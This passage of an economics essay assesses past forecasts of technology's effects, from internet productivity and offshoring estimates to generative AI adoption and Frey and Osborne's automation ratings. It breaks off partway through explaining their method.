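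The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has forecast growth both too high and too low, and over the long run these errors have largely cancelled out. CBO's February 2002 audit found that its five-year growth forecasts were about 2 percentage points a year too high in the late 1970s, slightly too low in the early 1980s, too high again in the late 1980s, and more than a point too low between 1992 and 1996. According to its 2023 audit, the five-year error averaged only 0.2 points over four decades, but the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a miss, was 1.1 points. Recessions and oil prices caused some of these errors, so they don't only reflect how well CBO forecast productivity.

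### Long-term growth forecasts around the world

Forecasters outside the United States were less balanced. In a study published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ayhan Kose, Franziska Ohnsorge and Naotaka Sugawara examined forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collected between 1998 and 2018. The forecasts covered average GDP growth six to ten years ahead in 38 economies, which account for about 90 percent of world output.

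On average, these long-range forecasts were 1.2 percentage points a year too high. Forecasts for three years ahead were 0.7 points too high, so forecasters were more optimistic about the distant future than the near future. The global forecasts made ten years earlier exceeded actual growth in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

The study also found the same habit in American productivity forecasts. Forecasters became more optimistic after several years of strong growth, and they cut their forecasts steadily after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 they expected the world economy to grow 3.3 percent in 2020, but by 2018 they expected long-term growth of only 2.5 percent. Meanwhile, smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning were spreading quickly. The SPF's median productivity forecast followed a similar path and had fallen to 1.3 percent by early 2023.

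These were forecasts of GDP, which also depends on population, investment and financial crises, and most of the outcomes fell in or after the worst global recession since the 1930s. The 1.2-point error therefore does not measure how much economists overestimate technology. Still, the forecasters in this sample mostly expected too much growth during two decades of rapid technical progress, which is evidence against the idea that economists' long-run growth forecasts are always too cautious.

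### Whether the statistics missed the gains

If official statistics undercount what computers produce, forecasters may have predicted the real economy better or worse than they predicted the published numbers. There are good reasons to suspect an undercount. To measure real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If a new phone costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, and the index misses this, they will record no increase in output. Anderson and Kliesen report that the government uses consumer price indexes this way for about 57 percent of business output. An error in those indexes therefore causes an error in measured productivity.

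Mistakes in measuring the computers that companies use as equipment do not affect measured labor productivity, because output and hours stay the same, but they change how much of its growth economists attribute to capital rather than TFP.

In the 1990s the people who distrusted the statistics were largely right. Alan Greenspan, an economist and then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had little confidence in the national totals, so he looked at individual industries and reports from companies instead. In 1996 and 1997 he argued that a large productivity improvement was under way. Colleagues who relied on the published totals worried that the economy was overheating, but later revisions to the statistics supported Greenspan's view.

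When productivity growth slowed after 2004, some economists similarly argued that the statistics missed gains from smartphones and free online services. The case is much weaker this time, because missing the same half a point of growth every year would not make growth appear to slow. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the undercount of annual growth had increased by more than a percentage point.

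In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined whether measurement errors explained the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. They found that official price indexes understated how quickly IT equipment was improving, and that for some types of equipment the problem had gotten worse. But American factories made more IT equipment between 1995 and 2004 than afterward, so correcting the prices raised estimated productivity growth more in the earlier period and made the slowdown slightly larger.

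In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. He estimated that annual productivity growth was about 1.5 percentage points lower after 2004. Over 11 years that compounds to about 18 percent, or around $3 trillion of annual output by 2015. The largest estimate he found of the value of internet-based services to users, beyond what they paid, was less than a third of that. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of rich countries, and that the slowdown was no worse where IT was a bigger part of the economy. If unmeasured IT were the cause, it should have been worse there.

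Byrne and his coauthors add that many of the benefits of free services are leisure, which GDP is not designed to include. An evening of free videos makes a person better off without raising any business's output per hour. The forecasters of 2004 were predicting business output per hour, so these uncounted benefits explain little of their overestimates.

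## The internet, prices and the location of work

Most productivity forecasts of the late 1990s treated the internet as part of the general spread of computers. Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin, economists at the Brookings Institution, tried to forecast the internet's effect on its own in *The Economic Payoff from the Internet Revolution* (2001), a collection of studies of eight sectors that together produced over 70 percent of US GDP. For each sector, academics looked at companies that already made heavy use of the internet, then estimated how much productivity would rise over about five years as the rest of the sector caught up.

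Rivlin and Litan (2001), in *The Economy and the Internet*, describe how Andrew McAfee of Harvard estimated the internet's savings for manufacturing. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, estimated that the internet had cut its costs by more than 5 percent. McAfee assumed that other manufacturers would save much less, 1 to 2 percent over five years, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year. The savings would eventually total $50 billion to $100 billion. In health care, two other researchers thought that moving insurance claims online could save $20 billion a year.

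Litan and Rivlin then added up the savings across sectors. Sullivan, in *Internet will boost productivity growth*, a Reuters report on their book, puts the total at $125 billion to $251 billion, or about 1.25 to 2.5 percent of GDP in a $10 trillion economy. Spread over five years, those savings match their forecast that the internet would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Manufacturing accounted for about two-fifths of the total, so a large part of the forecast rested on one company's estimate of its own savings, and that company sold the equipment. Rivlin, in *The "New Economy"*, called the results speculative and the total a guess.

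Nobody can properly judge how accurate this forecast was. Productivity growth was fast until about 2004 and then slowed by more than a percentage point, at least twice the largest effect that Litan and Rivlin expected from the internet. Revisions to a single year's statistics have also been larger than that effect. Companies bought computers, reorganized and went online at the same time, so there is no record of how productive they would have been without the internet. The slowdown is also consistent with the forecast, because many of the expected savings were one-time gains, which raise growth only while companies are making them.

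In one of the sector studies, Joseph Bailey of the University of Maryland found that online sales were about 1 percent of retail sales at the beginning of 2000, and thought they were unlikely to pass 10 percent in the foreseeable future. His forecast held for nearly twenty years. Online sales reached 5.6 percent of retail sales in 2013, passed 10 percent around 2019 and were about 16 percent by the mid-2020s.

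### Krugman and the fax machine

Krugman (1998) made the most famous forecast about the internet, and one of the least careful. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, an article for the technology magazine *Red Herring*, he wrote that the internet's growth would soon "slow drastically". He expected it to be clear by 2005 or so that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

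In the main article, Krugman argued that people overestimate technology. He had checked the innovations that Herman Kahn's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed as very likely, and found that only about a third had arrived. But most of those that did were in information processing, so Krugman was predicting disappointment in the one field where Kahn's optimism had been justified.

The fax prediction appeared in a list beside the article, with a short argument about Metcalfe's law. Under this law, the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other". Most possible pairs never do communicate, but a person needs only a few useful contacts to have a reason to go online. The number of internet users worldwide rose from under 200 million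 in 1998 to about a billion in 2005.

Krugman also wrongly predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999. Econlib (2010) credits him with one correct prediction from the list, a surge in raw-material prices.

In 2013 Krugman told Business Insider that the fax prediction came from a playful *New York Times Magazine* essay, written as if in 2098. The fact-checking site Snopes found that he had confused the essay, which dated from 1996 and did not mention the fax machine, with the *Red Herring* article. Krugman then said he could not remember writing that article, had clearly been trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong".

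In a 2023 column, Krugman conceded that the internet had not petered out, but he still defended part of his prediction, arguing that labor productivity and TFP growth over 25-year periods show no great boom after the internet's rise. This is good evidence against the view that the internet would permanently transform growth, but much weaker evidence for his comparison with the fax machine. At the low end of Litan and Rivlin's range, the internet would save $125 billion a year, which is almost certainly far more than the fax machine ever did but too little to stand out in 25 years of national statistics.

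### Prices and profit margins

Economists had reason to expect the internet to make prices more uniform. A shopper who has to drive between stores may pay $30 for a book that costs $25 across town. If the shopper can see both prices on a screen, the more expensive store should lose the sale. Sellers of identical products would have to match each other's prices, and competition would push those prices down toward cost. Rivlin and Litan expected lower margins for this reason, and pointed out that the lower margins would mostly transfer income from companies to consumers without raising productivity. They made an exception for companies that accumulated monopoly power.

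Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith of MIT tested the prediction early, using books and CDs, which are identical wherever people buy them. Online prices in 1998 and 1999 were 9 to 16 percent lower than store prices, as predicted. But online sellers' prices for the same book differed by an average of 33 percent. According to INFORMS's *Internet Brand Leaders Dominate Low Price Competitors, MIT Study Shows*, Amazon was the undisputed leader in books even though the leading sellers were not the cheapest.

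Online prices for the same product still varied widely more than a decade later, even though shoppers had had more time to learn. *Price Setting in Online Markets* (Gorodnichenko, Sheremirov and Talavera, 2014) used daily prices from a large comparison-shopping site between May 2010 and February 2012, covering more than 50,000 products in the United States and a similar number in Britain. The standard deviation of log prices for the same product was typically 23.6 log points in the United States and 21.3 in Britain. If log prices follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of American sellers of a typical $100 product charged between $79 and $127.

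The usual explanations account for little of this spread in prices. Temporary sales were not the main cause, because sellers that charged a high price for a product tended to keep it high. The spread grew as products got older. It remained large after Gorodnichenko and colleagues adjusted for some stores being more expensive in general, which should remove much of the effect of better service or a trusted name. Prices also stayed unchanged for about 7 to 20 weeks at a time, although sellers could change them at almost no cost.

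The best objection is that many of these prices hardly mattered, because shoppers never clicked on them. Clicks were concentrated on a small number of products and sellers, and the spread narrowed but did not disappear when the study gave more weight to prices that attracted them. The forecast was more accurate across borders. Gorodnichenko and Talavera (2017), in *Price Setting in Online Markets*, found that when the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars moved, online prices adjusted faster and more fully than store prices. Overall, the internet made prices more flexible and somewhat lower, but far from uniform.

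The forecast that the internet would thin margins did worse. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average American company's price was 21 percent above its marginal cost in 1980 and 61 percent above it in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that increase. Because the increase began well before online shopping, it isn't evidence that the internet raised margins, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the internet squeezed them across the economy.

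In 2001, Brad DeLong and Lawrence Summers predicted that a few large companies would dominate a growing share of the economy. They argued that information businesses have high up-front costs, spend almost nothing to serve another customer, and sell products that become more useful as more people use them. Rivlin replied that most of the economy would never produce information technology, and that the companies using it might face more competition. DeLong and Summers were clearly right about online businesses. In 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled about 90 percent of American queries.

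### The death of distance

Another forecast takes its name from *The Death of Distance*, a 1997 book by Frances Cairncross, an economic journalist at *The Economist*. She expected that the cost of communicating would stop depending on distance, and that companies would move any work done on a screen to wherever they found the best combination of skill and price. The first part came true quickly, and a video call to another continent now costs no more than one to the next street.

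High-paid work did not spread out as communication got cheaper. Robert Atkinson, Mark Muro and Jacob Whiton found that five metropolitan areas (Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego) accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in jobs in America's most research-intensive industries between 2005 and 2017. Specialists in the same city learn from each other and can change employers easily. Cheap communication may even strengthen such cities, because a company can run distant factories and call centers from an office there.

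Location also affects pay when the work is entirely remote. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, studied an online platform where people around the world compete for the same jobs. The worker's country explained almost a third of the variation in pay, and people in richer countries earned more. Differences in occupation and workers' measured characteristics did not explain this pattern. If distance no longer mattered, competition among employers should have brought these wages much closer together.

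The forecast looks better after 2020. The share of American workers who mainly worked at home rose only from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. The pandemic pushed it to about 18 percent in 2021, and it was still about 14 percent in 2023. Companies had most of the necessary technology before 2020, so forecasters had misjudged how long employers would take to trust it. Many of the new remote workers go to an office some days, so they have to live within commuting distance. But ADP Research, which studies payroll records, describes an unprecedented amount of work by employees who live in a different metropolitan area from their managers.

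### Blinder's offshorable jobs

Office work that could be done outside the office could also be done abroad. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* essay that 42 to 56 million US jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, could move abroad. He based this rough estimate on the industries people worked in. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, instead rated 817 occupations, using a database that describes what people in each one do.

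For each occupation, Blinder and a research assistant first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment, and if so, whether that whole workplace had to be in the United States. They used the answers to sort the occupations into four groups.

| Group | Where the work can be done | Examples | Score | Jobs in 2004 |
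|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Anywhere | Data-entry keyers, programmers, actuaries | 76–100 | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | Abroad, if the whole workplace moves | Factory workers, credit analysts | 51–75 | 20.7 million |
| Non-offshorable | At a workplace that must stay in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 26–50 | 8.8 million |
| Highly non-offshorable | At a specific US location | Child care workers, taxi drivers, doctors | 0–25 | 92.6 million |

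Within the first three groups, they gave lower scores to occupations that depend more on personal contact. Financial analysts scored 76 and sales managers 26. Blinder was unsure which cutoff to use, so he reported results for three. Counting only the top two groups, 22.2 percent of jobs were offshorable. The share rose to 25.6 percent when he included occupations down to a score of 37, and to 29 percent when he included the whole third group. Researchers later rated occupations for AI in a similar way.

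Blinder based these ratings on judgment and tested them against two alternatives. A mechanical ranking based on five measures of personal contact had a correlation of only 0.16 with his. A human resources professional also rated the occupations independently, and where both thought a job might move, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38. The two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent. Blinder reported a kappa coefficient, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.79, but this appears to be a mistake, because his formula and counts give 0.44. The national total was more consistent across methods than the individual ratings were. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, used a household survey and again found that about a quarter of US jobs were offshorable.

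Blinder wrote plainly that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually leave, but readers often missed this. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a critique from the think tank ITIF, said he thought one in three American jobs was likely to be "shipped overseas". Blinder did forecast, in the 2006 essay quoted by Econlib (2006), that the kinds of jobs that move offshore would "shrink dramatically" as a share of employment in rich countries, without causing mass unemployment. In the 2007 paper, he warned that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than BLS projected.

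In *Blinder on Offshoring*, the economist Gregory Mankiw (2007) made the calmer forecast that US unemployment would average about the same over the next thirty years as over the previous thirty. It averaged about 5.9 percent from 2008 to 2025, compared with about 6.2 percent in the thirty years to 2006, so he has been right so far. This does not settle his disagreement with Blinder, because Blinder did not expect mass unemployment either.

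Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) is a better test. It matched Blinder's scores to Census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the following decade. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 highly offshorable occupations gained jobs and 11 lost them, for a total loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next most offshorable group gained more than 1.5 million.

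BLS did better than Blinder here. Blinder had noticed that BLS's projected growth rates for 2004–14 had almost no correlation with his scores, and he took that as a reason to distrust the projections. But actual growth was also unrelated to his scores.

The scores did predict growth in working from home. By 2017, the share of people who worked at home was much higher in the occupations that Blinder considered most offshorable, and it had also grown most in those occupations. Blinder had correctly identified many of the jobs that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly moved them to American homes rather than abroad. Shared language and culture probably helped keep them in the country. The same technology lets foreigners buy services from Americans, and VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable* shows that between 1980 and 2003 the United States sold more computing and business services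 abroad than it bought.

Ozimek worked for Upwork, a platform for hiring remote freelancers, which had an obvious interest in good news about remote work. But his main test used public data, and its limits matter more than his employer's interest. An occupation can lose many jobs to other countries and still grow if demand for its work grows faster, so the test does not show how many jobs moved abroad. It covers only about the first half of Blinder's horizon of "a decade or two". It also measures employment but not pay, so it would miss the harm if foreign competition mainly holds down wages. Blinder had found that the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs already paid about 14 percent less than other jobs requiring similar education.

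### Free services, platforms and advertising

The eight sectors in Litan and Rivlin's study did not include publishing, entertainment or advertising. The researchers looked for savings in work that companies already did, such as processing claims and ordering parts, so they were unlikely to find new kinds of business. One of these was internet advertising, whose US revenue grew from about $8 billion in 2000 to about $259 billion in 2024.

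Rivlin expected GDP to miss many benefits, such as convenience and fewer medical errors. Free services are a larger omission. If a reader replaces a $200 newspaper subscription with free websites, consumer spending on news falls by $200, even if the reader prefers the websites. The national accounts treat the advertising that pays for the sites as a business cost, so the free news adds nothing to final output. A GDP forecast was therefore bound to be a poor guide to what people gained.

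Forecasters who concentrated on prices also missed the value of choice. A large bookstore could stock perhaps 100,000 titles, while an online seller could list millions. Postrel's *Choice trumps price on the internet* describes a 2003 study by Brynjolfsson, Smith and Yu Hu. They estimated that access to obscure books was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to American buyers in 2000, seven to ten times as much as the savings from lower prices.

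New occupations were equally hard to foresee. Laura Schultz of the Rockefeller Institute points out that few people in the 1980s could have imagined app developers or digital marketing consultants. Professional and business services, which include many of these jobs, grew from 15 percent of private service employment in 1980 to 20 percent in 2018. Forecasters could easily list and rate existing jobs. Blinder rated travel agents as not quite offshorable, but their employment roughly halved after 2000 because customers began booking their own trips online.

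Platforms, which bring together groups such as users and advertisers, also complicate the forecast that competition would push prices down to cost. Serving one more search costs Google almost nothing, and the user pays nothing, as predicted. But Google earns its profit from advertisers, who pay more when more people search. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published the standard economic model of such markets in 2003, two years after Litan and Rivlin's forecast.

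## How fast new technologies spread

Many economists expect AI to change the economy gradually even if its abilities improve quickly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The most common reason they gave for expecting only modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. Some technologists agree. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), all at Google or its parent company, wrote in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* that turning a technology into economic benefits "takes decades".

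### The S-curve

The standard model of diffusion is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A few people adopt a technology first, adoption speeds up as others hear about it, and it slows when few people are left to convert. The formula is

share using the technology = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling (the share who will ever adopt), *m* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *b* is the growth parameter, which sets how steep the curve is.

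On this curve, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who eventually will but haven't yet is e^(*b*(*t* − *m*)). The ratio is 1 to 9 at 10 percent of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold rise that takes ln(81) ÷ *b* years, or about 4.4 ÷ *b*. If *b* is 0.30, the rise takes 14.6 years. At 0.25 it takes 17.6 years, and at 0.35 it takes 12.6. An error of 0.05 in *b*, which would be hard to notice in the first few years of data, therefore changes the forecast by two or three years.

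The classic evidence for the curve comes from hybrid corn, which gave American farmers higher yields but required them to buy new seed every year. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to adoption in states and smaller farming districts, and described each place with three numbers: when adoption started, how fast it rose and the level at which it stopped. According to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, the curves explained at least 98 percent of the variation. Griliches (1960) found the same shape for combines, corn pickers and hay balers.

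Griliches explained all three numbers by profit. Seed companies first developed hybrids for the places where they could sell the most seed, and farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their incomes most. Iowa's farmers went from 10 to 90 percent adoption in four or five years in the late 1930s, which implies a *b* of about 1. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later. The study supports the expectation that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, but it doesn't show that adoption has to be slow.

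A curve that fits well afterward may still forecast poorly, because the early data contain little information about the ceiling. Suppose 5 percent of firms use a technology and the growth parameter *b* is 0.4. If all firms will eventually adopt it, 28 percent will be using it five years later. If the ceiling is 20 percent, only 14 percent will. When adoption was below 1 percent, the two curves would have looked almost identical.

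The ceiling on adoption can also move. Knudson's *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (1991) studied new wheat varieties in the United States and found that a model with a flexible ceiling, in which the technology could change and farmers could give it up, fit the data better than a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. Griliches later noted that his own curve had treated time as essentially an outside force. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the product changes every few months while firms are deciding whether to adopt it.

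### Why productivity gains come later

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for patience about new technologies in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped the whole factory. But this usually required a new building, and few owners wanted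 to scrap a factory that still worked. The economist Paul David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity in the 1920s to electrification.

Paul David compared computers with factory electrification to answer Solow's complaint that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics. His answer held up fairly well. Productivity growth rose about five years later, although the boom lasted only about a decade. However, the comparison cannot be used to predict when AI will raise productivity. Much of the delay in electrification came from factory buildings that lasted for decades, whereas a law firm can start using AI without changing offices.

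In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This average is a bad forecast for AI in the United States because it includes poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had spread faster. It also measures how long a technology took to arrive, not how much people then used it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

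The productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021, explains why statistics can mislead during the delay. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around new software. Output falls to $9 million with no change in hours, so measured productivity falls 10 percent, even though the ten workers were building something valuable. The next year all 100 return to their usual work, and the new procedures raise output to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 17 percent, but the real improvement over the original $10 million is 5 percent, and the company gave up $1 million of output the year before to get it.

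Statisticians mostly leave this kind of investment out of both output and capital. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added an estimate of the investment that went with computers and software, the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. The effect is plausible, but forecasters can abuse the argument, since almost any disappointing productivity figure could be the bottom of a J-curve. It deserves weight only when there is separate evidence that companies are reorganizing.

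### Whether adoption is smooth

Hybrid corn took more than 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of U.S. corn acreage, over three times as long as in Iowa. The national change was gradual largely because states switched at different times. An Iowa seed dealer who relied on the national rate would have greatly underestimated how fast local farmers would switch.

Telephone operators experienced an even sharper change. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines the American telephone company AT&T's move to mechanical switching. AT&T converted more than half of the US network gradually between 1920 and 1940, but each city changed over all at once, and most of its operators' jobs disappeared soon afterward. Young women entering the labor market later were about as likely to find work as before, because secretarial and service jobs grew. The women who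 had been operators were more likely to be in worse-paid work or out of work ten years later. An accurate forecast of the gradual national conversion would not have helped operators in a city that was about to convert.

Generative AI may be spreading just as unevenly. The best US data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track AI use. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows that the share of hours in which scientists used AI rose from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7 percent two quarters later, then fell to 10.1 percent. They also recorded a rise from 1.6 to 8.2 percent in two quarters in administrative and support services. These jumps could be real, but the groups are small. Poleg averages three quarters of data to get around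 this problem, and attributes one industry's drop in reported time savings, from 2.3 to 0.7 percent within a year, to noise.

The national curve has one real abrupt change, which followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey's researchers, reports that the share of adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 62 percent in May 2026. If everyone will eventually use it, a logistic curve through those two points implies that 29 percent of adults were already using it in November 2022. With a ceiling of 70 percent, the curve implies 21 percent. The true figure was close to zero. Millions of people then started within months of each other, which a single logistic curve cannot reproduce.

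### From trying AI to reorganizing work

Anyone with a smartphone can try a chatbot for free, so access is no longer much of an obstacle in the United States. Measures of deeper use are far lower. The first two rows below come from Equitable Growth and the rest from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
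| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Estimates of AI use vary so widely that the first row could be cited to show that AI is everywhere and the last to show that it hardly matters. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports new Census Bureau data in which about 55 percent of workers say they use AI on the job. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) describes a Census business survey in which only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. The same Federal Reserve note cites a third survey in which 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it, as TechInformed reported. Part of the gap arises because a company with 10,000 employees counts once in a survey of firms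 and 10,000 times in a survey weighted by workers, even if only one department uses AI. The questions also differ between surveys, and a manager may not know what the staff are using.

Equitable Growth reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time even when the software is free.

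Reorganized production is the hardest stage to measure. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) linked surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, workers reported productivity benefits, and new AI-related tasks were widespread. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Because employers were visibly changing how people worked, these results are consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but they are also consistent with a technology that has small effects. They cover only those two years, before AI systems could reliably carry out long tasks on their own.

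### A forecast for 2030

Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of US work hours generative AI would assist at the start of 2030. The median forecast was 10.1 percent, compared with an estimated 3.35 percent in late 2024. The economists also forecast 8.0 percent if AI progress was slow, 12.9 percent if moderate and 24.2 percent if rapid.

A future round of Bick, Blandin and Deming's study will determine whether the forecast was right, so the forecast can be compared with newer data. The survey asks workers who used AI in the past week how many days they used it and how long they actively used it on those days, in brackets such as "1 to 4 hours". The answers give a lower and an upper bound on assisted hours. The 3.35 percent figure is the midpoint of a range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent. Bick and colleagues explain in the notes to the current series that it also reports the midpoint.

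The series now begins at 4.1 percent instead of 3.35 percent, probably because *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), as revised in October 2025, gives a range of 1 to 7 percent for late 2024. The revision accounts for about a quarter of the apparent increase from the old 3.35 percent to the latest 6.3 percent.

Measured from 4.1 percent, the forecast looks slightly low so far. A straight line from there to 10.1 percent in early 2030 gives 5.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and constant percentage growth gives 5.3 percent. The actual figure was 6.3 percent, so the two paths are 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points too low. Against a baseline of no change since 2024, the skill score is 0.78 for the straight line and 0.55 for constant growth. These scores overstate the economists' skill, because 11 to 15 of the 18 months had already passed when they answered.

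The result for 2030 depends on which curve adoption follows from here.

| If assisted hours since late 2024 continue on | Share in early 2030 |
|---|---|
| A straight line | 11.8% |
| A logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 percent | 15.6% |
| A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent | 17.3% |
| Constant percentage growth | 18.4% |

All four are above 10.1 percent. A logistic curve through the same two points matches the economists' forecast only if its ceiling is about 11 percent, and they clearly expected a higher one, since their median forecast for 2050 was 40 percent. Their forecast is more likely to prove too low than too high. But the straight line exceeds it by only a small margin. If the latest figure is half a point too high, the line reaches only about 10 percent. And if the economists were really predicting that use would triple, their forecast from the revised starting point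 would be 12.3 percent, a little above the straight line.

The measure could become misleading before 2030 because it counts only the time a worker actively spends using AI. If someone spends five minutes giving an AI agent instructions and it then works alone for three hours, the survey records less than 15 minutes. A worker whose job disappears because of AI adds no AI-assisted hours. The forecast could therefore be right, or even too high, while AI does far more of the country's work than the economists expected.

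### Two readings of the evidence

These data could mean that software spreads faster than machines. Generative AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, while the factory robots of the 1980s needed expensive installation and sold far below forecasts. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* finds that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, workers adopted generative AI faster than the PC, and the general public adopted it faster than either the PC or the internet. If software does spread faster, economists who reason from the spread of electricity are using the wrong precedent.

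The other interpretation is that learning to use a technology well takes longer than buying it. Dividing the hours workers reported saving by the hours they used AI gives about 23 minutes saved per hour of use in late 2024 and about 21 minutes in mid-2026. Almost all the growth in time saved came from more use, and there was no sign yet that people had learned to save more time per hour. Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI formally. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*, reports Goldman Sachs figures, based on the Census survey, showing that fewer than 19 percent of US establishments had adopted AI by March 2026, essentially unchanged from the previous reading.

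The first reading fits the data on who uses AI, while the second fits the data on what has changed at work. Forecasters should assume that AI use will spread quickly and that productivity will respond more slowly. Economists who applied the pace of electrification to both would have underestimated how quickly people started using chatbots, but their output forecasts would have lost little accuracy so far.

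How long the second curve stays slow depends on whether better AI reduces the need to reorganize. A company can hire a capable person without redesigning its procedures, and the same might be true of an AI system that learned the job as a new employee does. But a more capable model would not remove legal obstacles such as privacy rules and liability for errors. An Equitable Growth column reports that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a common measure of exposure predicts that 61 percent would. The column suggests that privacy rules and the consequences of errors hold back the use of AI with sensitive records.

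## Which jobs AI would take

The measure that put medical secretaries at 61 percent is an exposure rating. Researchers have published many such ratings since 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization. A rating estimates only what machines can do, which is the first guess in a technology forecast. Because the ratings are listed by occupation, readers can easily mistake them for a list of jobs about to disappear.

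### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, built on Blinder's offshoring ratings but wanted to rely less on personal judgment. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks in each job and scores the abilities it requires. They and a group of machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each job, given enough data. They labeled 37 as fully automatable (1), including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the other 33 as not fully automatable (0), including surgeons, lawyers and waiters.

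They then chose nine O\*NET scores for abilities that they expected machines to lack for some time. Three concern perception and manipulation, such as manual dexterity. Two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern social intelligence, such as persuasion and caring for others. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones, found how these scores differed between the 1s and the 0s. It gave each occupation a number *f*, which was higher the more its nine scores resembled those of the jobs labeled 1, and converted that number into a probability:

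probability of computerization = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

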